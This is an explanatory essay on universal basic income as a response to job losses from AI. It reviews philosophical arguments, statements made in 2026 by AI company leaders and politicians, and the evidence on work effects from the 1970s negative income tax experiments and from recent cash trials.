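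The money comes from what Van Parijs calls external assets, meaning land, inherited wealth and other things that people receive without having made them. In his example, two people named Crazy and Lazy each get an equal plot of land. Crazy wants to work long hours and needs more than one plot, while Lazy wants to work very little. If Lazy rents some land to Crazy, both are better off, and Lazy has an income without working. The rent doesn't rob Crazy, who was entitled to only half the land. A basic income applies the same arrangement to a whole society.

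Taxing land and inheritances might not raise very much, so Van Parijs would also tax the gains people get from holding scarce jobs. If an employee earns $30 an hour and an equally capable unemployed person would do the work for $20, the extra $10 comes from the job's scarcity rather than the employee's effort. Van Parijs would set the tax at the rate that funds the highest basic income a society can sustain. The gains would grow if automation caused unemployment while wages stayed high. If wages fell until everyone had work again, the gains would shrink and the money for the basic income would have to come from capital.

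Many philosophers object that people who share in what a society produces have a duty to contribute to it. John Rawls, whose theory of justice influenced Van Parijs, thought that people who surfed all day off Malibu should find a way to support themselves and had no claim on public money. Stuart White, a British political theorist, developed the objection into a principle of reciprocity, which holds that it is unfair to live on other people's work if you are able to contribute but choose not to.

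Van Parijs replies that surfers aren't living on anyone's work if their income comes from assets that nobody made. They take their share of those assets and give up the wages that other people earn on top. This answer is persuasive for land but less so for jobs, since a job is only worth something because people do it. The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise in the 1990s: a "participation income" for anyone who works, studies, looks for work or cares for others. It keeps the duty to contribute, but someone has to check whether people are contributing.

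Automation weakens the reciprocity objection. Expecting people to contribute is reasonable when there is useful paid work for them, as there would be after a temporary shock and for most people in a partial loss, but much less so when machines do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply.

The inheritance argument doesn't depend on any loss of work. Mathematics and electricity were already common property in 1995, so if the argument is right, everyone has been owed a dividend for a long time and AI only makes it bigger. That is a strength for people who want a basic income anyway. As a response to unemployment, the argument has two gaps. An equal share might be too small to live on, and the inheritance belongs to the whole world, so a dividend for Americans alone would leave out the Kenyans and Brazilians whose writing also helped train the models.

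### What AI company leaders said in 2026

Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, that long-term income support will probably be necessary if job losses are large and permanently reduce the demand for labour. This support could be a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes, or it could take the form of universal capital accounts. Before that, he wants better data on job losses and measures to slow them, such as wage insurance, training grants and tax incentives for firms that keep their staff. He also thinks that people's need for purpose is ultimately more important than their need for money, and that policy can't supply purpose directly.

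Anthropic's framework, published alongside the essay, is more cautious. It has three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. Basic income appears only in the last, as one of several options that the company says it is "not yet ready to advocate". The US rate reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in the 1930s, so the threshold for that tier depends heavily on which peak counts. Capital accounts are in the first tier because they need years to grow. This partly answers Marinescu's worry about timing, but basic income would still depend on the winners agreeing to pay for it after they have won.

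Elon Musk predicts that work will become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10 or 15, and that everyone will receive a "universal high income". This depends on an enormous increase in output from AI and robots, which Musk described at Davos in January 2026 as "the path to abundance for all". Rogelberg notes that Musk has said little about what the payment would look like. Musk's prediction doesn't include an amount, a start date or a tax, so it is more a forecast than a policy.

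Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has moved away from basic income. He helped finance experiments with cash payments in the United States, but told *The Atlantic* in May 2026 that fixed payments alone wouldn't be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Altman now prefers "universal basic compute", a share of AI computing power for each person, or public wealth funds that would give citizens a stake in AI companies. *'Dr. Doom' Nouriel Roubini says we're headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026) mentions a report that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5% of the company, under a plan in which other AI firms would give similar stakes.

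These executives have a stake in basic income, since the promise of a payment later may make people more willing to accept job losses now. This is a reason to look closely at the conditions they set, though not to reject their arguments. Amodei supports a basic income only after severe and lasting damage, and Musk only after a boom.

### What politicians said

In March 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to upheaval in the labour market. His remarks drew attention because his party, the governing CDU, has long opposed a basic income. But he added, osna.fm reports, that people need purposeful activity and can't just stay at home watching videos. He expected economic growth to raise tax revenue, which would pay for rebuilding the labour market.

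By October, Wildberger had dropped the term "unconditional basic income", which he considered loaded, but still wanted to examine the concept closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. In the same interview he called for taxes on AI revenue to retrain people, for example as care workers, not to fund a basic income. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, reports that he backed away later that day, telling broadcasters he wasn't talking about new taxes, though he didn't rule them out for later. Cornelißen adds that he never named a rate or a timetable.

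At a government summit on 2 November, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI destroyed jobs. His party usually rejects the idea. According to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, Merz said that he saw many disadvantages in a basic income, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the next few years. The newspaper's headline presented this as sympathy for the idea, though Merz committed only to thinking about it.

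In Britain, the investment minister Jason Stockwood said early in the year that the government would have to consider "some sort of UBI" along with lifelong retraining, to give a soft landing to industries that AI eliminates. He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. A payment only to workers in those industries wouldn't be a basic income, and the government would again have to decide whose job AI had taken.

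In June, President Donald Trump told reporters that he would soon meet executives of leading AI companies to discuss "giving back" to the public, and predicted that the public would become very rich (Fortune, 2026). He didn't say whether people would receive cash, shares or something else.

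## What did the negative income tax experiments find?

Opponents of a basic income often predict that people who receive one will stop working. The US government was worried enough about the same effect from a negative income tax to pay for four experiments between 1968 and 1982, and Canada ran a fifth, called Mincome, in Manitoba. Recipients did work less, but how much less is still disputed, partly because the experiments had serious flaws.

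### How the experiments worked

Researchers picked low-income families at random and promised some of them a negative income tax for a fixed number of years. The others formed a comparison group and kept whatever welfare they could get. *The Work Response*, Burtless's survey for a 1986 conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes the four American designs. Most of the research in the Canadian experiment, Mincome, concerned Winnipeg, where the sample was 1,200 households according to *Manitoba's Mincome experiment* (Canadian Museum for Human Rights). Mincome also covered Dauphin, a farming town where every family could take part. *The Town with No Poverty* (Forget, 2011) describes the terms.

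| Experiment | Sample | Guarantee | Withdrawal rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 two-parent families | 50% to 125% of the poverty line | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 families, 85% of them two-parent | 50% to 100% | 30% to 70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 Black families, 59% headed by single mothers | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
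| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 families, 39% headed by single mothers | 92% to 135% | 50% or 70%, or a rate that fell as income rose | 3 years for most, 5 for a quarter, 20 for a few |
| Mincome, 1974–79 | 1,200 households in Winnipeg, and all of Dauphin | In Dauphin, 60% of Canada's low-income line | In Dauphin, 50% | 3 years |

The researchers varied the guarantee and the withdrawal rate separately so that they could tell the income effect from the substitution effect and predict the results of plans they hadn't tested. Suppose two families each lose 50 cents of benefit per dollar earned, but one has a guarantee of $10,000 and the other $12,000. An extra hour of work pays them the same, so if they work different amounts, the cause is the extra money. Now suppose both have a guarantee of $10,000, but one loses 30 cents per dollar earned and the other 70 cents. If each earns $8,000,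 the first receives $7,600 in benefits and the second $4,400. The second family gets less for an extra hour of work, but it is also poorer, so comparing withdrawal rates alone mixes the two effects. Researchers can separate them by using the comparison of guarantees to estimate the income effect.

The researchers tended to assign poorer families to less generous plans to save money, because generous plans cost the most for very poor families. This made the plans hard to compare. In Seattle and Denver, among men with a 50% withdrawal rate, those with the lowest guarantee cut their earnings by $962 and those with the highest by only $592. But 96% of the men on the low guarantee had started with incomes below $7,000, against 26% of the men on the high one. After Burtless adjusted the two groups to have the same mix of incomes, the low guarantee raised earnings by $753 and the high one cut them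 by $1,994, though these estimates are based on very few men.

### How much less people worked

On average across the four American experiments, husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year than the comparison group (7%), wives 93 fewer (17%) and single mothers 133 fewer (17%), according to Burtless. At 40 hours a week, that is about three weeks of full-time work for husbands, a little over two for wives and a little over three for single mothers. The percentage drop was larger for wives than for husbands because wives had worked only about 550 hours a year.

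Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings*, combined the same experiments differently and estimated that husbands worked about two weeks less a year, and wives and single mothers about three. Young people also worked less. Forget attributes most of the drop among teenagers, mostly boys, to taking a first job later, and suspects that some of them were staying in school.

In the Gary, Seattle and Denver experiments, people who stayed in work hardly changed their weekly hours. Most of the reduction in work came from people who held jobs for less time and then spent longer out of work. A worker displaced by a machine would also have to choose how soon to take another job.

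The results varied widely from place to place. *Labor Supply Effects of the New Jersey-Pennsylvania Graduated Work Incentive Experiment* (Watts and Cain) reports that white families worked significantly less, but Black and Spanish-speaking families did not. The results may have been weak partly because the comparison group could claim welfare. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) notes that New Jersey opened one of the country's most generous welfare programmes to two-parent families in January 1969, a few months after the experiment began.

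People would probably have cut their hours more if the payments had been permanent, at least under a generous plan. Among Seattle and Denver families with five-year payments, the largest reduction in hours was 13% for husbands, 27% for wives and 32% for single mothers. For husbands, this was about twice the reduction in the three-year group. But a short experiment can also exaggerate the response. During three years of a high withdrawal rate, people lose less income by taking time off, so those who were already going to take a long break have a reason to take it then. Burtless thinks the long-run effect of a modest negative income tax is at most a third larger than the experiments imply.

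### Earnings lost per dollar paid

The reduction in work was only a few weeks a year, but the fall in earnings was large relative to the payments. Two-parent families in the Seattle and Denver experiment received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the comparison group, in 1985 prices, while husbands and wives together earned about $1,800 less. Their earnings therefore fell by about 67 cents for each extra dollar of benefit, and the programme spent $3 for every $1 it added to their income. Single mothers' earnings fell by only 39 cents per dollar.

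The economist Robert Hall, commenting on Burtless's survey at the conference, called this ratio a mystery. The payments transfer money between people rather than using it up, and the ratio looks large mainly because the net payment is small. Hall preferred to express the loss as a percentage of earnings, which in Seattle and Denver was about 6% for husbands and 18% for wives. Burtless's ratio is the relevant measure if the aim is to raise poor families' cash incomes, and it is discouraging. But it leaves out the time families gained at home, which they evidently valued.

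### What went wrong with the data

Families on the negative income tax had a reason to hide earnings that the comparison group didn't, because every dollar they reported cut their payment. In Gary and in Seattle and Denver, researchers checked what people said against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. In Gary, the fall in earnings disappeared entirely when researchers used the employers' reports. In Seattle and Denver, it nearly disappeared for wives, while husbands and single mothers had mostly told the truth.

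Burtless replies that hidden earnings cost taxpayers as much as lost ones. Orley Ashenfelter, the other commentator, disagrees, because a national programme could calculate payments from the official records. Burtless answers that those records could arrive up to 18 months late. A basic income avoids part of the problem because nobody has to report earnings to receive it, but the tax that pays for it gives people a similar reason to hide income.

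Families also left the experiments or stopped answering the surveys, and they didn't do so at random. In *Nonparametric Estimates of the Labor-Supply Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs*, Ashenfelter and Plant (1990) tried to measure the effect on work in Seattle and Denver with as few assumptions as possible, using the random assignment and a simple weighting of the families. They concede that the uneven survey responses leave the results ambiguous.

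The most damaging problem was found much later, when Riddell and Riddell checked whether the families due to receive payments resembled the comparison group before any money arrived. They did in Denver, New Jersey and Winnipeg. In Seattle, husbands in the payment group had been earning about $159 a month less, when the average was only $392. The whole comparison group had joined in December 1970, but half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971, after layoffs at Boeing had pushed the city's unemployment rate to 14%. Something similar happened in Gary, where the steel industry began to collapse in the middle of enrolment. Seattle and Gary would have been the best guide to how people use a guaranteed income after mass layoffs, because a dominant employer in each was shedding workers in large numbers, but their results are the least reliable.

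For the remaining places, Riddell and Riddell used fuller data. The original New Jersey analysis had used only the 693 of 1,357 families in which the couple stayed married and answered most of the surveys. Mincome closed without a final report, and most of its records stayed on paper. The one published study of work in its randomised sample, by Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson, found that men worked only 17 fewer hours a year and wives only 15 fewer. The figure for men combined husbands with single men. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce those figures. They digitised missing paper records, which enlarged the Winnipeg sample by 65%, to 821 couples.

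| Estimate | Husbands, hours a year | Wives, hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Burtless, average of four US experiments | −119 (7%) | −93 (17%) |
| Riddell and Riddell, Denver | −173 (10%) | −101 (21%) |
| Riddell and Riddell, Winnipeg | −123 (8%) | −144 (26%) |
| Riddell and Riddell, New Jersey and Pennsylvania | −35 (2%, not significant) | −86 (36%) |

Riddell and Riddell describe these responses as far greater than the accepted view suggests. That is certainly true of Manitoba. Elsewhere the percentage reductions are large, but the reductions in hours are not very far from Burtless's averages. For example, the 36% reduction for New Jersey wives amounts to about two weeks of full-time work, because few of them had jobs.

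However, the same two economists found in *Welfare versus Work* (2021) that single parents already on welfare in Denver and Manitoba worked more under the negative income tax, presumably because they kept more of what they earned. Earlier researchers had found that even this group worked less, and *The negative income tax* (Moffitt, 1981) had concluded that the promise of stronger work incentives than welfare might not be well founded. A negative income tax replaces welfare for some families and is new money for others, so its effect on work depends heavily on what benefits people were getting before.

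### The divorce finding

The most politically damaging finding concerned marriage rather than work. Researchers in Seattle and Denver reported that separation rates were 57% higher among Black couples on the negative income tax than in the comparison group, and 53% higher among white couples. A plausible reason is that each partner could rely on the guarantee after a separation, and the two might receive more apart than together. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had been one of the strongest advocates of a guaranteed income, withdrew his support. Forget holds the finding largely responsible for the failure of President Carter's welfare reform.

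Later researchers disagreed about whether the payments made couples more likely to split up. Michael Keeley used a different method in 1987 and still found a sizeable increase, but Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data in 1990 and rejected the original result. Riddell and Riddell analysed Seattle and Denver separately. In Seattle the payments appeared to raise the chance of a split by 7 percentage points, but random assignment failed there. In Denver the estimate is 1.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in Winnipeg there was no increase. Wives who received payments in Winnipeg were 12 points more likely than the comparison group to say they were happy with their marriage. The Denver estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of several points, but the original claim of an increase of more than half is no longer well supported.

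### Dauphin, the town where everyone could join

In the other experiments, families receiving payments usually lived among neighbours who weren't. In Dauphin, anyone in the town and its surrounding district, about 10,000 people, could receive payments if their income was low enough. About a third of families qualified at any one time, many for small amounts. The researchers never analysed the Dauphin records, which stayed in 1,800 boxes until Evelyn Forget went looking for them decades later.

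Forget used the province's health insurance data and matched each Dauphin resident with three similar people elsewhere in Manitoba. Hospital stays in Dauphin fell by 8.5% relative to the matched group, especially for accidents, injuries and mental health. Forget argues that the guarantee worked as insurance, which reduced stress even in families that never claimed it. Pupils in Dauphin were also more likely to go on from grade 11 to grade 12, the last year of high school, than pupils in comparable places, but only while the payments lasted. The school figures are totals for the town, so they don't show whether the pupils who stayed on came from families that received money.

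The hospital result has not held up well. Green (2021), in *A Reanalysis of ‘The Town with No Poverty’*, showed that Dauphin's hospital use started out higher than the matched group's and was already converging with it before the payments began. The fall relative to that group continued for seven years after the payments ended and was steepest then, which the payments can't easily explain. After allowing for this trend, Green found that hospital use rose by about 5% during the payments. People weren't necessarily sicker, because a secure income can let someone take time off work for an operation. Birth weight, which doesn't depend on when people choose to see a doctor, did not change. Dauphin therefore provides no good evidence that a guaranteed income saves money on hospitals.

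Accounts of work in Dauphin differ even more. The Dominion, a Canadian newspaper, reported that only new mothers and teenagers worked less, and this version is popular with supporters. Calnitsky and Latner (2017), using data that nobody had analysed before, found that labour market participation fell by 11.3 percentage points. They attribute nearly 30% of the fall to community effects and the rest to families' own payments. People may find it easier to stay at home when their neighbours do too. If so, experiments on scattered families underestimate the effect of a universal payment. The exact size of the fall deserves some caution because it comes from a comparison between towns, not a randomised experiment, but the claim that almost nobody worked less is hard to sustain. *Minimum income*, a summary of the project, still says there is "no reason to fear a collapse in labor supply".

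### How both sides came to cite the same studies

In 1970, while Congress was debating President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, his administration encouraged the researchers to release preliminary figures. These showed little change in work, and critics dismissed them as premature. By the late 1970s, opponents were presenting similar figures as a disaster for the labour market.

An honest summary of the results can stress either 7% fewer hours for husbands or 67 cents of lost earnings per dollar of benefits. Burtless judged the reductions smaller than most opponents had feared and larger than advocates had hoped. He also thought that policymakers focused more on the certainty that redistribution has a cost than on the evidence that the cost is small.

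An article in *Vice*, which Riddell and Riddell quote, called Mincome "a staggering success" because hours worked fell by only 1% for men and 3% for married women. Those figures come from Hum and Simpson, and nobody can now reproduce them. Critics such as Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry and Jim Manzi emphasise that nearly every group in the experiments worked less. *A Universal Basic Income and Work* (2014), an economist's blog post, accepts this but objects that none of the experiments tested a true universal basic income.

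### Payments that do not shrink with earnings

For poor families, that objection is weaker than it looks. As the earlier worked example showed, they would have the same income under a basic income as under a matching negative income tax, so they should respond similarly to both. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments* (2005), by people who ran them, also considers the two policies similar enough for evidence about one to inform the other.

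A basic income funded by oil revenue or a tax on capital would have no withdrawal rate, so only the income effect would apply. In Burtless's summary, a 1% rise in income with the reward for work unchanged reduces hours by roughly 0.07% to 0.18%. At that rate, a payment that raised a family's income by a third would cut its hours by about 2% to 6%, somewhat more than Hoynes and Rothstein estimate. Ashenfelter distrusts such numbers because the simple comparisons in Seattle and Denver showed no clear link between how much people worked and their plan's generosity or withdrawal rate. He suspects that the estimates mostly reflect what the modellers already believed.

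The experiments are much less informative about everyone else. They enrolled few well-off families and raised nobody's taxes to cover the cost, whereas a basic income would enroll most of the country and raise most people's taxes. Simulations based on the Seattle and Denver results found that with a guarantee at the poverty line and a 70% withdrawal rate, 15% of couples would receive payments and would cut their hours by about 21%. With a 50% rate, recipients would cut their hours by only 10%, but total work by couples would fall by 3.5% instead of 1.5%, because 39% of couples would receive payments.

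Higher taxes might also lead some taxpayers to work more, and a 1982 simulation found this effect was large enough to raise total earnings. Burtless warns that the simulation applies the behaviour of low-income families to people with middle and high incomes, who pay most of the taxes.

The experiments were also too small to change their local labour markets. Burtless notes that if recipients and other workers compete for a limited number of jobs, unemployed people will take some of the work that recipients give up. If automation made jobs scarce, total hours worked could therefore fall by less than recipients' hours.

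## Do people work less in recent cash trials?

Recent cash trials measure only the income effect. In the best of them, $1,000 a month made people about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job and cut their work by one to two hours a week. A German trial and a Finnish trial found no fall in employment, and across 30 American trials employment rose slightly on average. Most of the trials were too small to detect a fall of 4 points, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

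### The OpenResearch study

The trial that Vivalt and colleagues report is usually called the OpenResearch study, after the organisation behind it. Sam Altman helped to fund it. It enrolled 3,000 people in northern Illinois and north central Texas, most of whom had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month. Participants' household income averaged about $29,900 in the year before they joined, and 58% had a job.

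Everyone received $50 a month at first. Then the researchers picked 1,000 people at random and raised their payments to $1,000 from November 2020 to October 2023, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50. The delay gave people who were likely to lose interest time to drop out before the draw, when their leaving couldn't unbalance the two groups. The $50 gave the comparison group a reason to keep answering questions. About 97% of participants took part in the 18-month interviews and 96% in the 30-month interviews, far higher rates than in the 1970s.

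| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants in work | 63% | −4.1 points |
| Participant's weekly hours | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Participant's yearly income, without the payments | $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Weekly hours of participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Household's yearly income, without the payments | $48,200 | −$3,200 |

Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. For each extra dollar, their own income fell by about 16 cents and their household's income by about 28 cents. The household figure is less certain. When interviewers asked for total household income as a single number, the gap between the two groups was $4,300 a year, or 38 cents per dollar. The researchers reduced that estimate to $3,200 because the same kind of question had exaggerated the fall in participants' own income.

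Even 38 cents is well below the 67 cents in earnings that two-parent families in Seattle and Denver lost for each extra dollar of benefit. This is probably partly because the old payments shrank as earnings rose, which added a substitution effect by reducing the gain from working.

Partners appear to have cut their hours by about as much as the participants did, roughly 1.2 hours a week on average. But this average includes the two-thirds of participants who didn't live with a partner at the start. If the estimate is right, each partner worked about three and a half hours less a week. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the result is no longer statistically significant after they correct for the many outcomes they tested. Still, a study that followed only the person receiving the money would miss nearly half of the estimated reduction in work.

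As in Gary, Seattle and Denver in the 1970s, most of the reduction came from people being out of work rather than working shorter weeks. Recipients mainly left their only or main job, and few gave up a second one. Many low-paid jobs don't let people choose their hours, and 44% of employed participants said at the start that they would prefer to work more or less. Spells without a job averaged 7.8 months in the comparison group and 0.8 months longer among recipients.

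The gaps in earnings and employment widened through the second and third years, then narrowed as the payments neared their end and recipients made more effort to find work. After the payments stopped, the gap in the payroll records was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The gaps may have widened because people were drifting away from work, or because they needed time to make changes such as starting a course, though education explains little of the widening. Because everyone knew when the payments would stop, the trial can't show how far the gaps would have widened under a permanent payment.

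### What recipients did with the time

Participants used a phone app to record what they did on randomly chosen days. Recipients worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure, travel other than commuting, and miscellaneous activities. The data rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, looking for work or improving their skills.

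OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes some individual participants. Nathan cut a 50-hour week in half to be with his four-year-old son. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played games. Tara lived on the money while she completed a year of job training, then got a full-time job at a multinational company. These stories don't show how common each choice was, but they show that "leisure" covers very different activities.

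The trial also tested one of the main arguments for a basic income, that people who can afford to wait will find better jobs. Recipients were more likely than the comparison group to apply for work, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications every three months, against an average of 5.5. They seem to have searched more selectively or less intensively. Vivalt and colleagues measured 35 features of people's jobs, including pay, benefits, training, stability and how fairly managers treated them, and found no overall improvement. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Some recipients did find better jobs. One, named Lisa, took a lower-paid job with prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later.

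The trial is strong evidence that a payment doesn't help the typical low-paid worker find a better job within three years. It doesn't test whether employers would improve bad jobs if everyone could refuse them, because a thousand people across 19 counties are too few and too spread out to put pressure on employers.

Recipients did not make up for the lost work in other ways. They were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more likely to start one. People in their twenties may have studied slightly more, but older people did not. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability or health problem, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, but this difference had faded by the final interviews.

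Before the results came out, the researchers asked 43 economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict them. Their average forecast of the fall in work was fairly accurate, but they wrongly expected pay to rise.

The effects differed between groups. In the survey data, recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar people in the comparison group, while those over 30 were no less likely. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. Recipients whose household income was already above the poverty line reduced their earnings more than poorer recipients did. Vivalt and colleagues treat all these differences as exploratory, since some would appear by chance among so many comparisons.

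### Why the employment effect doubled between releases

Vivalt and colleagues first reported in July 2024 that employment fell by 2.0 percentage points. They later raised the estimate to 3.9 points, and since January 2026 it has been 4.1. Many summaries still give the first estimate.

The earlier figure relied on what people said in surveys. The later ones also use the payroll reports that employers must file with the state every quarter for unemployment insurance. The two sources give quite different answers:

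| Source | Fall in the share with a job | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 2.3 points | −0.1 to 4.7 |
| Payroll records only | 6.6 points | 2.7 to 10.5 |
| Both combined | 4.1 points | 0.8 to 7.4 |

A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data. Here a negative number means that employment rose.

Payroll records miss most contract and gig work, so a recipient who left a warehouse job to drive for a delivery app would appear to have stopped working. But the researchers found no sign that recipients moved into such work. Surveys can instead understate any drop in work, because people may not admit that they have stopped working. In a companion study, recipients came to value work more and to judge people without jobs more harshly, which might make them less willing to admit it.

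The combined estimate uses payroll records for 1,907 people and surveys for 368 who hadn't given permission to use their records. The survey group is so small that it could lower the estimate from 6.6 to 4.1 points only if its answers showed no fall in employment at all. That result may well be due to chance. A fall of about 4 points is a reasonable central estimate, but 2 and 7 are also plausible.

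### Germany: no fall in employment, but only 107 recipients

*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how a cash trial in Germany affected work. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid recipients €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. From more than two million applicants, the researchers chose people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and weren't long-term unemployed. They sorted these people into groups of 32 similar people and picked two from each group to receive the money. The charity could afford only 107 recipients, whom the researchers compared with 1,580 others.

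In social security records, employment fell by only 0.3 percentage points more among recipients than in the comparison group. The confidence interval runs from a 5.2-point reduction to a 4.6-point increase, so the trial rules out a mass exit from work but not a reduction of 4.1 points, the American estimate.

The standard error measures how much a trial's estimate would vary by chance, and a trial is likely to detect an effect only if the effect is at least nearly three times as large. The German trial's standard error was 2.5 points, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more. It would miss a true effect of 4.1 points more than 60% of the time. A larger comparison group would hardly have helped, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the 107 recipients.

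The German results on hours are similar to the American ones. Recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more. Full-time employment fell by 5.1 percentage points and part-time employment rose by 3.0, which suggests that some people moved to shorter weeks instead of leaving work. The cost of employing recipients, including tax and social contributions, fell by €145 a month, or 12 cents per euro paid out, while American participants' own income fell by 16 cents per dollar. None of these German changes is statistically significant at the 5% level. Recipients did apply for fewer new jobs, and they changed employers no more often than the comparison group.

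The University of Economics in Vienna, where one of the researchers works, announced the findings under the headline *Basic Income: Research Disproves Expectations* (2026). The public and academic experts had indeed expected a larger drop in work. The trial found no significant rise in part-time work, but it was so small that only a rise of about 6 points or more would have counted as significant.

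### Finland: recipients who were already unemployed

Finland's experiment came closest to the situation of someone who has lost a job. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a basic unemployment benefit of about the same size. Recipients no longer had to look for work, and they kept receiving the money if they found work.

They were therefore no richer while unemployed, but gained considerably more from taking a job than before. If losing benefits keeps unemployed people out of work, more of them should have gone back to work. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen found no effect on employment in a 2022 analysis that Bernhard and colleagues cite.

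This result counts against both the prediction that people would work less without a duty to look for work and the prediction that they would work more if they kept the payment after finding a job. Many recipients may have lacked skills, good health or a nearby employer, and a payment that continues after they start work doesn't fix any of these problems. Workers whose occupations have disappeared could face the same obstacles.

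### Thirty American trials with a positive average

Supporters of guaranteed income often cite the dozens of smaller pilots that American cities have run. Kevin Corinth and Hannah Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute collected the results in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. Of the 122 pilots they found, 52 had published results for individuals. Of those 52, 35 assigned payments at random, and 30 of the 35 reported employment outcomes.

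The payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 points in these 30 trials. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, they lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the results the review lists for each trial.

| Trial | Recipients | Change in share employed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | 1,067 | +0.2 |
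| OpenResearch | 1,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton, California | 695 | −5 |
| The other 26 trials, simple average | 100 to 402 each | +1.4 |
| All 30 trials, weighted by recipients | 10,781 | −0.4 |

The average of +0.8 gives every trial the same weight, so 100 people in Columbia, South Carolina, count as much as 3,202 in Los Angeles. Weighting the trials by their number of recipients makes the average slightly negative, but the small and large trials still differ by more than 4 points.

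Much of the variation between the trials' results is due to chance. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and a typical trial lost 37% of its participants before the end. A trial that started with 150 recipients and a comparison group of 175 would end with about 95 and 110. If around half of them were in work, the margin of error on the difference in employment between the groups would be about 14 percentage points. If the true effect were a fall of 4 points, such a trial could easily report anything from a fall of 18 to a rise of 10.

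The employment gain reported for the pilot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reflects changes in only a few households. The Harvard Crimson reported that full-time employment rose from 36% to 40% among the 130 recipient households, a gain of about five households, and fell by two points in the comparison group, a loss of about three. The review records a gain of 17 points for the same trial because it counts any paid work, not just full-time jobs, at the time of the last payment.

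But chance errors raise results as often as they lower them, so they should mostly cancel out across 26 trials. The margin of error on the trials' average is only about 3.4 points, so chance could turn a true effect of −2 into an estimate of +1.4, but it would rarely turn a true effect of −4 into that estimate. Some of the gap probably has another cause, most likely dropout.

Suppose a payment cuts employment from 50 people in every 100 to 47, and 63 of every 100 people in each group answer the final survey. In the comparison group, people with and without jobs are equally likely to answer, so the measured employment rate is correct at 50%. Among recipients, 33 of the 47 with jobs answer, but only 30 of the 53 without jobs do. The measured rate for recipients is therefore 52%, and the researchers report that the payment raised employment by 2 points when it actually lowered it by 3.

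A modest difference in who answers is enough to reverse the result. Nobody knows whether this happened in the city trials, and the bias could run the other way. Nearly all of those trials also relied on surveys alone. In the OpenResearch study, almost everyone answered, but the surveys still showed a much smaller fall in employment than the payroll records did. If people in the city trials misreported their work in the same way, the trials' results would be too favourable even if nobody had dropped out.

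Some trials also measured employment in unusual ways. The Baltimore trial, for example, counted unpaid household work as employment. A few results are too large to be due to chance alone, such as a rise of 20 points in Denver and a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland. Either the payments had very unusual effects there, or the people who stayed in the two groups weren't comparable.

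The large trials also have problems. Los Angeles lost 55% of its original sample, so its size makes the estimate precise but not trustworthy. Chelsea paid people for only nine months, and its total payment was the smallest of all 30, which may be why employment there didn't fall. The average of −3.2 therefore combines one very good study, two others with similar results, and one that paid people much less.

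### Which results deserve the most weight

Both advocates and sceptics can cite these trials. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and has funded pilots, reviewed more than 40 of them in *What happens to work when people receive a guaranteed income?* (2026) and concluded that "cash strengthens—not undermines—employment". It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. But part of its evidence comes from participants' own accounts and from studies without random assignment, and a rise in employment during a pilot is weak evidence that the cash helped if there is no comparison group. For example, employment among OpenResearch recipients rose from 58% to 72% over the three years, and it rose from 59% to 74% in the comparison group, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

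Counting how many pilots had good results is a poor method, as is taking a simple average, because both treat weak trials the same as strong ones. The trials that deserve the most weight assigned payments at random, kept nearly all their participants and checked people's answers against official records. The OpenResearch study did all three, and so did the German trial, though it was small. A city pilot with 110 recipients, a third of whom didn't answer the survey, provides very little evidence whatever result it reports.

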